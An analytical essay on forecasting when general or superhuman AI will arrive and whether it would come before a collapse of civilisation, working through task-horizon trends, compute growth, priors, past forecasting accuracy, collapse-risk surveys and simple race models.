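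The AI Futures Project doubts that any finite task length is the right target. An AI system that equalled skilled people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which a constant doubling time can never produce, so growth would have to accelerate. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the doublings take 40 months in total (4 ÷ 0.1) and the horizon becomes infinite in August 2029. If each takes 5% less time, this happens in December 2032. METR's data are too noisy to distinguish a 5% reduction from a 10% one, or either from no reduction.

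For this reason, the AI Futures Project now gives more weight to *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Its milestone, the Automated Coder, is the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now about 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that the milestone corresponds to an uplift of about 20. If u is today's uplift, the wait is:

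months = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (u − 1))

With u = 2, this gives 21 months, or spring 2028, but the starting figure is uncertain. Anthropic's employees estimated an average uplift of 4 in an internal survey, which would give 13 months. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04, from a METR study of programmers, would give 44 months.

The group also extrapolated the revenue of AI companies. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo takes as a reason for somewhat more confidence. This agreement is weak evidence, because the same people chose the inputs for each method and the group admits it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The latest forecasts also assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible.

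Extrapolation works best over short periods because the trend has to continue for only a few more doublings. Even so, FRI's experts seem not to have relied on it. When they answered, the longest 80% horizon was about 1.5 hours. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach eight hours by autumn 2027, but the experts' median date was 2030 and superforecasters said 2028.

### The next few decades: computing power

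A trend in test results is of little use for predicting 2045, so longer forecasts usually start from the resources that go into AI. Ajeya Cotra built the best-known model of this kind in *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020). She estimated how many calculations it would take to train a transformative AI system and when somebody would be able to afford them.

Cotra used biology to estimate how much computation training a general AI might take. If a brain does about 10^15 operations a second, a person who has lived for a billion seconds, or 32 years, has used about 10^24 operations. Repeating the whole of animal evolution might take 10^41. Developers have passed the lower figure many times over without producing general AI, so human learning must be far more efficient than their methods. Cotra weighted several estimates across this range and arrived at a median date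 of about 2050, which she moved to 2040 two years later.

The computing power used to train leading AI models has grown at least fourfold each year, according to Epoch AI's *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4–5x per Year* (2024). Better chips account for only part of this growth, and most of the rest comes from higher spending. If a training run cost $5 billion in 2026 and the cost tripled every year, a run would cost $405 billion in 2030 and $98 trillion in 2035, close to the output of the whole world economy. Electricity and chip factories would run short well before then, so growth in spending must slow. Many forecasters expect this to happen around 2030.

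A simplified model shows how slower growth in computing power affects forecasts. It assumes that the largest training run in 2026 uses 10^27 operations and that general AI needs between 10^27 and 10^41, with each of the 14 factors of ten equally likely. If computing power grows fourfold each year, it covers 0.6 of a factor of ten a year, and the yearly chance of reaching general AI is between 4% and 5%. If growth falls to 40% a year after 2030, computing power covers only 0.15 of a factor of ten a year, and the yearly chance falls to about 1.3%. The total chance is then 17% by 2030 and 38% by 2050. If fourfold growth continued throughout, training runs would reach 10^41 operations, the top of the range, by 2050.

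Halstead's estimates for the Automated Coder also imply a yearly chance that falls with time, from an average of about 24% until January 2030 to 13% over the next five years. The AI Futures Project told a reader that its model projects that computing power and the number of researchers will grow more slowly further into the future, which spreads the late part of its forecast over more years.

The main weakness of the argument is that progress also comes from better algorithms, which let developers do more with the same chips. AI systems that take over research could speed up this progress just as the growth in hardware slows. But researchers test new algorithms with large experiments, which also need computing power. The date of the slowdown is also uncertain. Halstead expected more spending on AI infrastructure by mid-2026 than he had in December, which could postpone the slowdown or make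 it sharper.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reach their low figure by multiplying the chances of ten events that they think must all happen by 2043:

| Event | Chance |
|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI systems learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Companies build good, cheap robots in large numbers | 60% |
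| Production of chips and power increases massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| A pandemic doesn't derail progress | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. Removing the last five rows raises it only to 1.1%, so most of the scepticism concerns technology and cost. Each figure is supposed to assume that the events above it have happened, which is hard to do. A world that had invented the algorithms and made AI learn faster than people would have very strong reasons to cut costs and build chips. If the first five chances were each 80%, with the last five unchanged, the product would be 12%. The requirement for robots also makes this a stricter test than FRI's, since a system that did only office work could transform the economy without passing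 it.

### A century: the record of other technologies

Forecasts for 2100 can't rely on guesses about the hardware of 2080. Tom Davidson suggested another starting point in *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He imagined somebody who knows that researchers have been trying to build general AI since 1956 without success, but knows nothing about how close they are.

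Each year counts as an attempt with the same unknown chance of success. After n failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is:

P(next year) = 1 ÷ (n + 1/p)

Here p is the chance the observer would have given the first attempt. The chance of success falls a little with every failure. With p = 1/2, this is Laplace's rule of succession, but that value would have given the researchers of 1956 even odds of succeeding within a year. Davidson looked at how often other ambitious research programmes had succeeded and how rarely technology had transformed the world, and chose about 1/300 as his central figure.

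By the end of 2026, researchers will have failed 70 times. The chance of success within the next T years is then T ÷ (T + 369), which gives about 1% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 17% by 2100. With Laplace's value of p, the figures would be 5%, 25% and 51%. The result for 2100 depends heavily on p, and there are only a few loosely similar historical cases to base p on.

Counting by years also ignores that a year of AI research in the 2020s involves far more people and computers than one in the 1960s. Davidson therefore also counted attempts by the amount of research done and computing power used. His central estimates in 2021, which combined all these methods, were an 8% chance of general AI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100.

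These figures are much lower than FRI's 80%, but they leave out everything that anyone has learned from the AI systems themselves, which FRI's experts could take into account. A reader can start from Davidson's figure and adjust it for that evidence. If the abilities of current systems are ten times as likely in a world where general AI comes by 2030 as in one where it doesn't, a prior of 1% becomes about 10%. The method is most useful for 2100, long after today's trends will have ended, and least useful for 2030.

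### How earlier forecasts fared

AI researchers have tended to expect specific achievements later than they happened. In 2022, they thought AI would not write simple Python code until about 2027. A year later they said 2025, though AI could arguably do it already, as 80,000 Hours points out. In the 2023 survey, they expected AI to take 22 years, until 2045, to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematical journals. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026 probably qualifies. They expected AI to take 27 years to solve problems as hard as the Clay Institute's prize problems.

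Forecasts of task horizons have also been too cautious. In April and May 2026, experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) expected the longest 80% horizon at the end of the year to be 3.4 hours. METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos before the survey closed. After an earlier round of questions, FRI noted in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent test results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

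Enthusiasts have often expected progress too soon. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI has progressed at 70% to 90% of the speed in its scenario *AI 2027*. The scenario also had China centralising its AI companies by mid-2026, which did not happen. The leaders of AI companies have been too optimistic in the past, though 80,000 Hours says they have been among the most accurate about recent progress.

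Metaculus' median forecast for general AI has moved both earlier and later. In 2020, it was about 50 years away. By February 2025, it was April 2030, according to a copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), but by July 2026 it had moved later, to October 2032. The forecast for a "weakly general" system, an easier question, also moved later. It was December 2026 at the end of 2024, according to a copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, and August 2028 by July 2026. The expected wait was therefore still about two years after 19 months had passed.

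Researchers' dates for general AI have changed less than headlines suggest. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a median probability of general AI that reaches 50% between 2040 and 2050 and 90% by 2075. AI Impacts' figure of 2042 for every task falls in the same decade, although the two surveys had different definitions and respondents.

People who forecast one year of AI progress accurately may not be the best at forecasting the next thirty. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with people who expected it later. The second group forecast the events of 2025 slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

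## Will superhuman AI come before a collapse of civilisation?

People who forecast a date for AI usually assume that laboratories and chip factories will still exist then. Even if superhuman AI is possible and researchers are on course to build it, it would not arrive if civilisation collapsed first. Collapse here means a loss of population, industry and institutions large enough to halt advanced technology, temporarily or permanently.

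### A race between two hazards

Suppose that superhuman AI has a constant hazard rate, *a*, and collapse has a constant hazard rate, *c*. In any short period, the chance of each event is proportional to its rate. Whenever one of them finally happens, the chance that it is AI is therefore:

P(AI first) = a ÷ (a + c)

Suppose the annual chance of collapse, *c*, is 0.2%, or one collapse every 500 years on average. If the annual chance of superhuman AI arriving, *a*, is 2%, the chance that AI comes first is 2 ÷ 2.2, or 91%. If *a* is 0.1%, that chance is 0.1 ÷ 0.3, or 33%.

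Those figures cover all future time. The chance that AI arrives within T years, with no collapse before it, is:

P(AI first, within T years) = a ÷ (a + c) × (1 − e^(−(a + c)T))

| Yearly rates | AI first, within 100 years | Collapse first, within 100 years | Neither within 100 years | AI first, eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2%, collapse 0.2% | 81% | 8% | 11% | 91% |
| AI 0.1%, collapse 0.2% | 9% | 17% | 74% | 33% |

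With the lower AI rate, it takes 333 years on average for either superhuman AI or collapse to happen, and neither rate is likely to stay the same for that long.

The formula also assumes that superhuman AI is possible. Multiplying the result by the probability that it is possible removes this assumption. If that probability is 90%, the two answers fall from 91% to 82% and from 33% to 30%.

Doubling *a* changes the odds as much as halving *c*, but the AI forecast matters more in practice because people disagree about it more. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) experts' 80% chance of general AI before 2100 is equivalent to about 2% a year. Davidson's central estimate of 2021, 20% by 2100, is equivalent to about 0.3% a year, and Kokotajlo's figures for the next few years come to more than 10% a year. Some of these forecasts are for AI that is less than superhuman, so the rate for superhuman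 AI should be somewhat lower. The next table gives the chance that AI comes first for rates in this range.

| AI, per year | Collapse 0.05% a year | Collapse 0.2% a year | Collapse 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 67% | 33% | 17% |
| 0.3% | 86% | 60% | 38% |
| 2% | 98% | 91% | 80% |
| 10% | Over 99% | 98% | 95% |

Someone who thinks superhuman AI has a 2% chance of arriving each year can be wrong about the risk of collapse by a factor of ten and still be right to expect AI first. If the chance of AI is only 0.1% a year, the answer depends on the risk of collapse.

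Someone who can't choose between AI rates should average the probabilities that result from them. With collapse at 0.2%, AI rates of 2% and 0.1% give a 91% and a 33% chance that AI comes first, so weighting them equally gives 62%. Averaging the rates first, to 1.05%, would give 84%, which is too high because it ignores the possibility that the rate is as low as 0.1%.

Changes in the rates can matter more than any of this. Suppose the AI rate starts at 2% but halves every ten years as promising ideas run out, while the collapse rate stays at 0.2%. The chance that AI comes first is then only 24%, compared with 91% if the AI rate stays at 2%, even though both cases start with the same rates. A rising AI rate has the opposite effect. If AI systems speed up AI research, most of the chance of superhuman AI falls in the next few decades, before collapse has had much time to happen.

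### How likely is a collapse?

No large survey has covered collapse in quite this sense, but several have covered disasters of similar size. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, paid 169 domain experts and superforecasters for accuracy and for persuading one another. They estimated the chance of a catastrophe, in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years, and of extinction, in which fewer than 5,000 people remain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives their median estimates.

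Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) uses a different category, existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* explains that this can be extinction, a collapse from which people never recover, or a dystopia they never escape. A temporary collapse doesn't count, however terrible it is.

The most recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey run from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It used the tournament's 10% threshold, but respondents gave separate forecasts for rapid and slow AI progress. The last column of the table shows each estimate as a constant yearly rate.

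| Forecaster | Date | Event | Chance | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament experts | 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.29% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100 | 9% | 0.12% |
| Tournament experts | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 6% | 0.08% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | About 1 in 6 | 0.18% |
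| FRI experts | 2026 | Catastrophe by 2100, if AI progress by 2030 is rapid | 15% | 0.22% |

None of these events would necessarily cause a collapse. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed perhaps 3% to 6% of the world's people, and the Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's. Neither ended the civilisation it struck. A disaster that killed 10% of the world's people might not stop AI research for long. But a war could stop it for years while killing far fewer people, if it destroyed the few factories able to make advanced chips and the one company that makes the most advanced machines for printing them.

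The estimates are also not very reliable. According to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) announcement, the public's estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million when FRI asked for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages. An FRI employee replied that this probably affected the tournament's participants less, since most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities, but nobody has yet shown how much less. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risk unusually seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

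Accuracy on short-term questions doesn't show whose long-term forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compared participants' accuracy on 38 questions that now have answers with their estimates of risk by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. It also found that participants had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and domain experts 8.6%, to an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. Such errors are a reason to raise *a*, but they are little evidence about *c*.

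Forecasts of the cause of a catastrophe can contradict one another. *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023) collects Metaculus forecasts of what would be responsible if a global catastrophe occurred. AI got 41%, nuclear war 33%, biotechnology 27%, climate change or geoengineering 5% and nanotechnology 3%. These add up to 109%, even without asteroids or natural pandemics. Different people answered each question, and no one had to make the answers consistent. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a forum post, complains that some combined forecasts of existential risk differ by more than a factor of ten.

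Ord says that each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low, and the evidence has changed since he wrote. *The Precipice Revisited* reported that extreme warming had become less likely. Emissions were heading for the lower half of the range that scientists had considered, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. The paper also reported that nuclear risk had risen, because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire, and funding for work on arms control had collapsed.

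### When AI is the cause

The comparison depends heavily on which disasters the forecasts include. Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 includes a risk of about 1 in 10 from AI whose goals conflict with people's. A superhuman AI system would have to exist before it could destroy civilisation, so that outcome counts as superhuman AI coming first. Ord's other risks come to roughly 8% over the century, or 0.08% a year.

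The same correction applies with more force to FRI's 15%. In the survey's rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, so most of the 15% is risk that comes after superhuman AI. The experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 in that scenario at only 1%. The slow scenario, in which AI is still just a capable assistant in 2030, is a better guide to what might happen before superhuman AI. The experts gave AI-related catastrophe a 2% chance by 2100 in that scenario, and attributed about 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI. Dividing 2% by 30% suggests a total catastrophic risk of around 7%, or 0.1% a year. This is approximate, because the two medians may come from different people.

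A collapse rate of 0.2% a year is fairly pessimistic. If the collapse rate is 0.1% instead, the chance that AI comes first rises from 91% to 95% with an AI rate of 2% a year, and from 33% to 50% with an AI rate of 0.1%.

AI could still cause a collapse before it becomes superhuman. Ord worries that language models will help more people to engineer dangerous pathogens. The experts in FRI's 2026 survey gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. They most often expected cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure. Such an event would be far too small to end civilisation, but a larger one might happen in the same ways.

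Fear of superhuman AI might be enough to cause a collapse before anyone builds it. Harris (2016), in *How the gains we make in AI could ultimately destroy us*, imagined a superintelligent machine that thought a million times faster than its makers, so that a country six months ahead would in effect be 500,000 years ahead. He thought that even rumours of such a breakthrough could make people "go berserk". Ord argued similarly in July 2026 that if the United States were about to build something that could neutralise China's nuclear weapons, China would have a strong incentive to attack before it was finished.

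Risks of this kind break the assumption that the two rates are independent. Suppose that collapse has a background rate, c₀, and that work on AI adds a further risk equal to some fraction, *k*, of the AI rate:

P(AI first) = a ÷ (a + c₀ + ka)

With an AI rate of 2%, a background rate of 0.1% and *k* at 0.1, AI comes first 87% of the time. Faster progress raises this chance, but it can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 + *k*), which is 91% here. A more dangerous race, with *k* at 0.5, would limit it to 67%.

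Dependence between AI progress and the risk of collapse can also make AI more likely to come first. AI might reduce the background risk, for example by speeding up the design of vaccines, and Mandel notes that people could need a general AI to avert some other calamity. War has both set back and advanced technology in the past. The Second World War wrecked much of the world's industry, but wartime spending also funded some of the first electronic computers.

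### Can anything except collapse stop AI?

Harris allows only one exception to continued progress, the destruction of civilisation, and offers nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid as possible causes. His claim is about stopping progress *permanently*, "generation after generation". This makes it harder to refute, since a ban, a depression or a loss of interest might last for decades and still end, but it also makes the claim less useful for predicting what will happen this century.

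Chalmers's defeaters also include decisions not to build AI. He sorts defeaters using the principle that people will do something if they are able to, want to enough, and are in reasonably favourable circumstances. Failures can therefore be *situational*, such as a disaster or a shortage of resources, or *motivational*, such as indifference or a decision that the thing would be bad. He admits that the line between a bad situation and a lack of ability is blurred. A world without enough energy to train an AI system could count as lacking the ability, or as having the ability but no chance to use it.

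The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument, complained in an article published by the technology think tank IEET that without a classification and analysis of defeaters, the argument amounts to saying that something is true unless something else proves it false. Chalmers's published paper classifies the defeaters but doesn't estimate how probable they are, and Chalmers thought that nothing within the study of AI could settle that. Pigliucci's complaint is therefore a fair criticism of the argument as a forecast, but not as an argument about what people and machines are capable of.

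Jesse Prinz, another philosopher, thinks a defeater is close to certain. In the opening of Prinz, in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, he says that Chalmers's argument proves "both too much and too little". His reasoning starts from Nick Bostrom's simulation argument and goes roughly like this:

1. If a singularity is likely, superintelligent beings have probably arisen already.
2. Such beings would run many simulations of worlds like ours, so simulated people would greatly outnumber unsimulated ones.
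3. We are therefore probably simulated.
4. Our creators would see a superintelligence inside the simulation as a threat, and would probably destroy us before we built one.

Chalmers, who has some sympathy with Bostrom's argument, disputes the last step. Scientists today often run many simulations at once and look only at the statistics afterwards. Superintelligent beings might likewise simulate millions of universes overnight without watching any of them. An unobserved simulation has few ways to influence its creators, so they would have little reason to interrupt it.

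That reply is reasonable, though neither philosopher has evidence of how such beings would behave. Prinz's conclusion also doesn't rule out AI that merely surpasses the best people. He expects the destruction to come before AI++, Chalmers's term for vastly superhuman AI, but creators who waited until they felt threatened might allow plenty of time for the less advanced kind.

Prinz also points out that people may destroy themselves with disease, weapons or environmental damage before any singularity. Chalmers answers "Perhaps so, perhaps not", and says he is content with a conclusion that holds only in the absence of defeaters. That condition is reasonable, but it means that his argument doesn't show whether the singularity or a disaster will come first. Judging that requires probabilities for the disasters Prinz describes, and the surveys suggest that the chance of one this century is well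 below 50%.

### A deliberate halt

People could also choose to stop developing AI. Loss of interest alone seems unlikely to end the work now. Governments and companies cut funding for AI in the 1970s and again around 1990, when systems disappointed them, but researchers carried on with less money and the funding came back. Active prevention is the more serious possibility, because some AI developers now say they want the race to slow down.

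Ord favours an international moratorium on superintelligence that would last until people had made a compelling case for lifting it. He denies that incentives make one hopeless. Scientists can clone mammals, yet no laboratory is openly cloning people, mainly because most researchers think it wrong. Checking that a rival has stopped is harder, but he recalls that the Cold War powers dealt with a similar problem by cutting bombers in half and leaving the pieces where the other side's spy planes could see them. Governments might similarly destroy equal numbers of AI chips, or control the few companies that make the equipment for producing them.

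The comparison with cloning is imperfect because a country that refuses to clone people gives up very little, whereas one that refuses to build powerful AI may fear losing its wealth and defences to a country that builds it. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, so a ban would have to grow stricter to stay equally effective. A moratorium with a 90% chance of surviving each decade would have only a 35% chance of lasting a century.

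A temporary halt to AI development has little effect on whether AI eventually arrives before a collapse. Suppose AI has an arrival rate of 2% a year and collapse a rate of 0.2%, and a moratorium cuts the AI rate to 0.1% for fifty years. The chance that AI eventually comes first falls from 91% to 83%. The effect on people alive today is much larger, because the chance that AI arrives within those fifty years falls from about 61% to 5%.

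If the world also had a 1% chance each year of imposing a ban on AI development that lasted for ever, superhuman AI would come first 63% of the time, a ban 31% and a collapse 6%. A ban would then be five times as likely as a collapse to prevent superhuman AI. Harris's view that there is no brake on AI development implies that the annual chance of such a ban should be close to zero, but his only argument is that intelligence is too valuable for people to give up. He may have been thinking of people who don't yet believe they are in danger. Some experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected smaller disasters to push governments into protective measures before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

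The same survey gives a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but these had already been released. Such restrictions show that governments will act on powerful AI, but they fall far short of halting its development, because a company can still train the next model and use it internally.

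### Fewer people

Progress could also fade without any disaster. Robin Hanson, the economist who asked Chalmers what he meant by "soon", has argued in a series of essays in the 2020s that falling birth rates could bring innovation almost to a stop for centuries. New ideas come from people, and larger economies reward more of them. Most countries, including nearly all those that do the most research, now have too few births to replace their populations. Hanson expects innovation to dwindle once the world economy begins to shrink.

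The size of the effect depends on birth rates. If women have 1.5 children each on average, every generation is almost 30% smaller than the one before, which works out at about 1% a year. Suppose that the number of researchers falls at the same pace. The total amount of research that people will ever do is then finite:

remaining research = current yearly research ÷ rate of decline

At a decline of 1% a year, that is 100 years' worth at the starting level, spread ever more thinly over all future time. Thorstad's figures for chips and drugs strengthen Hanson's case, because they show that steady progress has needed *growing* research effort. Progress could easily stall if a shrinking workforce faces harder problems.

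Whether population decline prevents superhuman AI depends on how much more research is needed to build it. The United Nations' 2024 projection has world population rising until the mid-2080s, to about 10.3 billion. If research effort stayed level until 2085 and then fell by 1% a year, the total from now on would equal about 160 years of research at today's rate. Population decline would permanently prevent superhuman AI only if building it took more research than that, and very few forecasters think it does.

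Research effort needn't shrink with the population. The world has around nine million full-time researchers, roughly one person in 900, so even a much smaller population could employ more than that. AI systems are also starting to do some of the work, so a shortage of researchers would become serious only if AI hadn't already helped to relieve it.

Hanson expects the decline to end because small groups with high birth rates, such as the Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews, will eventually make up most of the population. About 400,000 Amish people live in North America, and their numbers have doubled roughly every 20 years. At that rate they would reach eight billion in a little under 300 years. Nobody knows whether a world descended from groups that distrust modern technology would want to resume AI research. Extrapolating a birth rate over three centuries is also unreliable, since many groups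 that once had large families no longer do.

So falling population is a good reason to think that *a* could shrink in the twenty-second century. This matters for forecasts that AI will take another 150 years, but hardly affects forecasts that it will arrive by 2050.

### Fewer resources

An older argument is that shortages of materials or pollution will cripple industry. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and their colleagues made it in *The Limits to Growth* (1972), using a computer model called World3 that linked population, industrial output, food, pollution and non-renewable resources. In its standard run, industry has to spend more and more of its capital on extracting resources as the richest deposits run out. It then can't replace its worn-out machinery, so output falls, and food production and population follow before 2100. When the modellers doubled the resources, growth lasted longer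 and pollution caused the collapse instead.

The arithmetic of growth gives the argument its force. If the current rate of use would exhaust a resource in s years, and use grows at a rate r, it actually lasts:

T = ln(1 + r × s) ÷ r

A 100-year supply lasts 46 years if use grows by 3% a year. Finding five times as much extends this only to 92 years.

Critics of this argument focus on r, which strongly affects the formula's result and isn't fixed. As a material becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it, recycle it, search for more or switch to something else. If use falls by 1% a year, all future use adds up to only 100 years' worth at the current rate, so a supply of that size never runs out. The economist William Nordhaus objected in the 1970s that models of this kind left out these responses. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals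 would become cheaper over ten years, after inflation, and won. Simon was partly lucky, since he would have lost the same bet in many other decades.

Gaya Herrington compared World3 with data up to about 2020 and found that two of its scenarios fit best. One assumes doubled resources and ends in collapse, while in the other technology avoids the worst. This is less alarming than a match with the collapse scenario alone. The two scenarios hardly differ until after the period she examined, so we can't yet tell from the data which fits better.

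Ord puts existential catastrophe from environmental damage other than climate change, including the exhaustion of critical resources, at about 1 in 1,000 over a century. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* suggests that even this is too high, though it acknowledges having no real argument. Both judgements concern a permanent loss. A long industrial decline would be more likely, but it would take time. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, so a government that cared enough could keep AI research supplied well into a decline. Only a severe shortage would stop the research altogether, but a milder one might well make *a* smaller.

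### Would a collapse only delay AI?

If survivors rebuilt civilisation, they could go back to building AI. Suppose a disaster killed 90% of the world's people. About 800 million would remain, as many as were alive in the mid-eighteenth century. Growing at 1% a year, they would need about 230 years to return to eight billion.

Societies have recovered from past disasters at very different speeds. Hiroshima regained its pre-war population little more than a decade after the atomic bomb, helped by the rest of Japan, which was still functioning. Europe took around two centuries to replace the people it lost to the Black Death. After the western Roman Empire fell, no European city reached the size of ancient Rome until London did around 1800. None of these cases resembles a global collapse, in which no undamaged region could send food, tools or teachers.

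William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), thinks recovery is likely even after very large losses. Survivors would have libraries and ruined cities full of refined metal, and unlike the first inventors, they would already know that electricity, vaccines and computers are possible. His main worry is that people have already used much of the coal and oil near the surface, which a second industrial revolution might need. Water power and charcoal could replace some of that fuel, at a higher cost and on a smaller scale.

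AI would probably be among the last technologies to return after a collapse. Making an advanced chip takes thousands of specialised suppliers, extremely pure materials and skills that aren't fully written down. A population of 100 million might support railways and hospitals long before it could support a modern chip factory. Even so, Ord wrote that he knew of no solid account of how a nuclear war with the arsenals of the time could end civilisation *permanently*, though he expected those arsenals to grow.

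The race formula can include recovery. If each collapse has a chance R of ending in a full recovery, after which the race begins again at the same rates, then:

P(AI eventually) = a ÷ (a + c × (1 − R))

With an AI rate of 0.1%, a collapse rate of 0.2% and R at 90%, AI has an 83% chance of arriving eventually but a 33% chance of arriving before the first collapse. Someone who predicts that AI will eventually arrive can therefore be right even if civilisation collapses first, which Harris's word "permanently" allows.

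The same rates might not apply the second time. Survivors with less energy available would make slower progress, and they might forbid AI if they blamed it for the disaster. Mandel also warns that a long slump could leave people without the technology to deal with the next threat. Each of these lowers the chance of eventual AI, but the size of the effect cannot be estimated from any historical case.

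### What surveys assume away

Many forecasts exclude by design the possibility that civilisation collapses before superhuman AI arrives. For example, when AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would be able to do every task, it told them to assume no major disruption to science. Their December 2024 answer, a 50% chance by 2042, therefore assumes that nothing goes badly wrong, so the actual chance has to be lower.

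Collapse alone makes very little difference. A 50% chance over 18 years corresponds to a constant AI rate of about 3.9% a year. Putting that into the formula for a limited period, with collapse at 0.2%, gives:

0.0385 ÷ 0.0405 × (1 − e^(−0.0405 × 18)) ≈ 49%

"Major disruption" covers much more than collapse, though. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate the chances of avoiding delays from regulation, AI itself, war, a pandemic and a depression, and these multiply to 38%. Applying that to AI Impacts' 50% figure would cut it to 19%. This probably goes too far, since some of those disruptions would come after the AI, and their 30% chance that war derails progress is high. If disruptions had a 20% chance of pushing AI past 2042, the corrected figure would be 40%.

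The correction grows with the length of the forecast. At 0.2% a year, the chance of a collapse is under 4% by 2042 but about 14% by 2100, and there is also more time for treaties, wars and depressions to intervene. The correction applies only where the question assumed no such disruption. AI Impacts' question about occupations didn't make that assumption, so its date of 2098 may already include some allowance for disaster, though nobody can tell how much.
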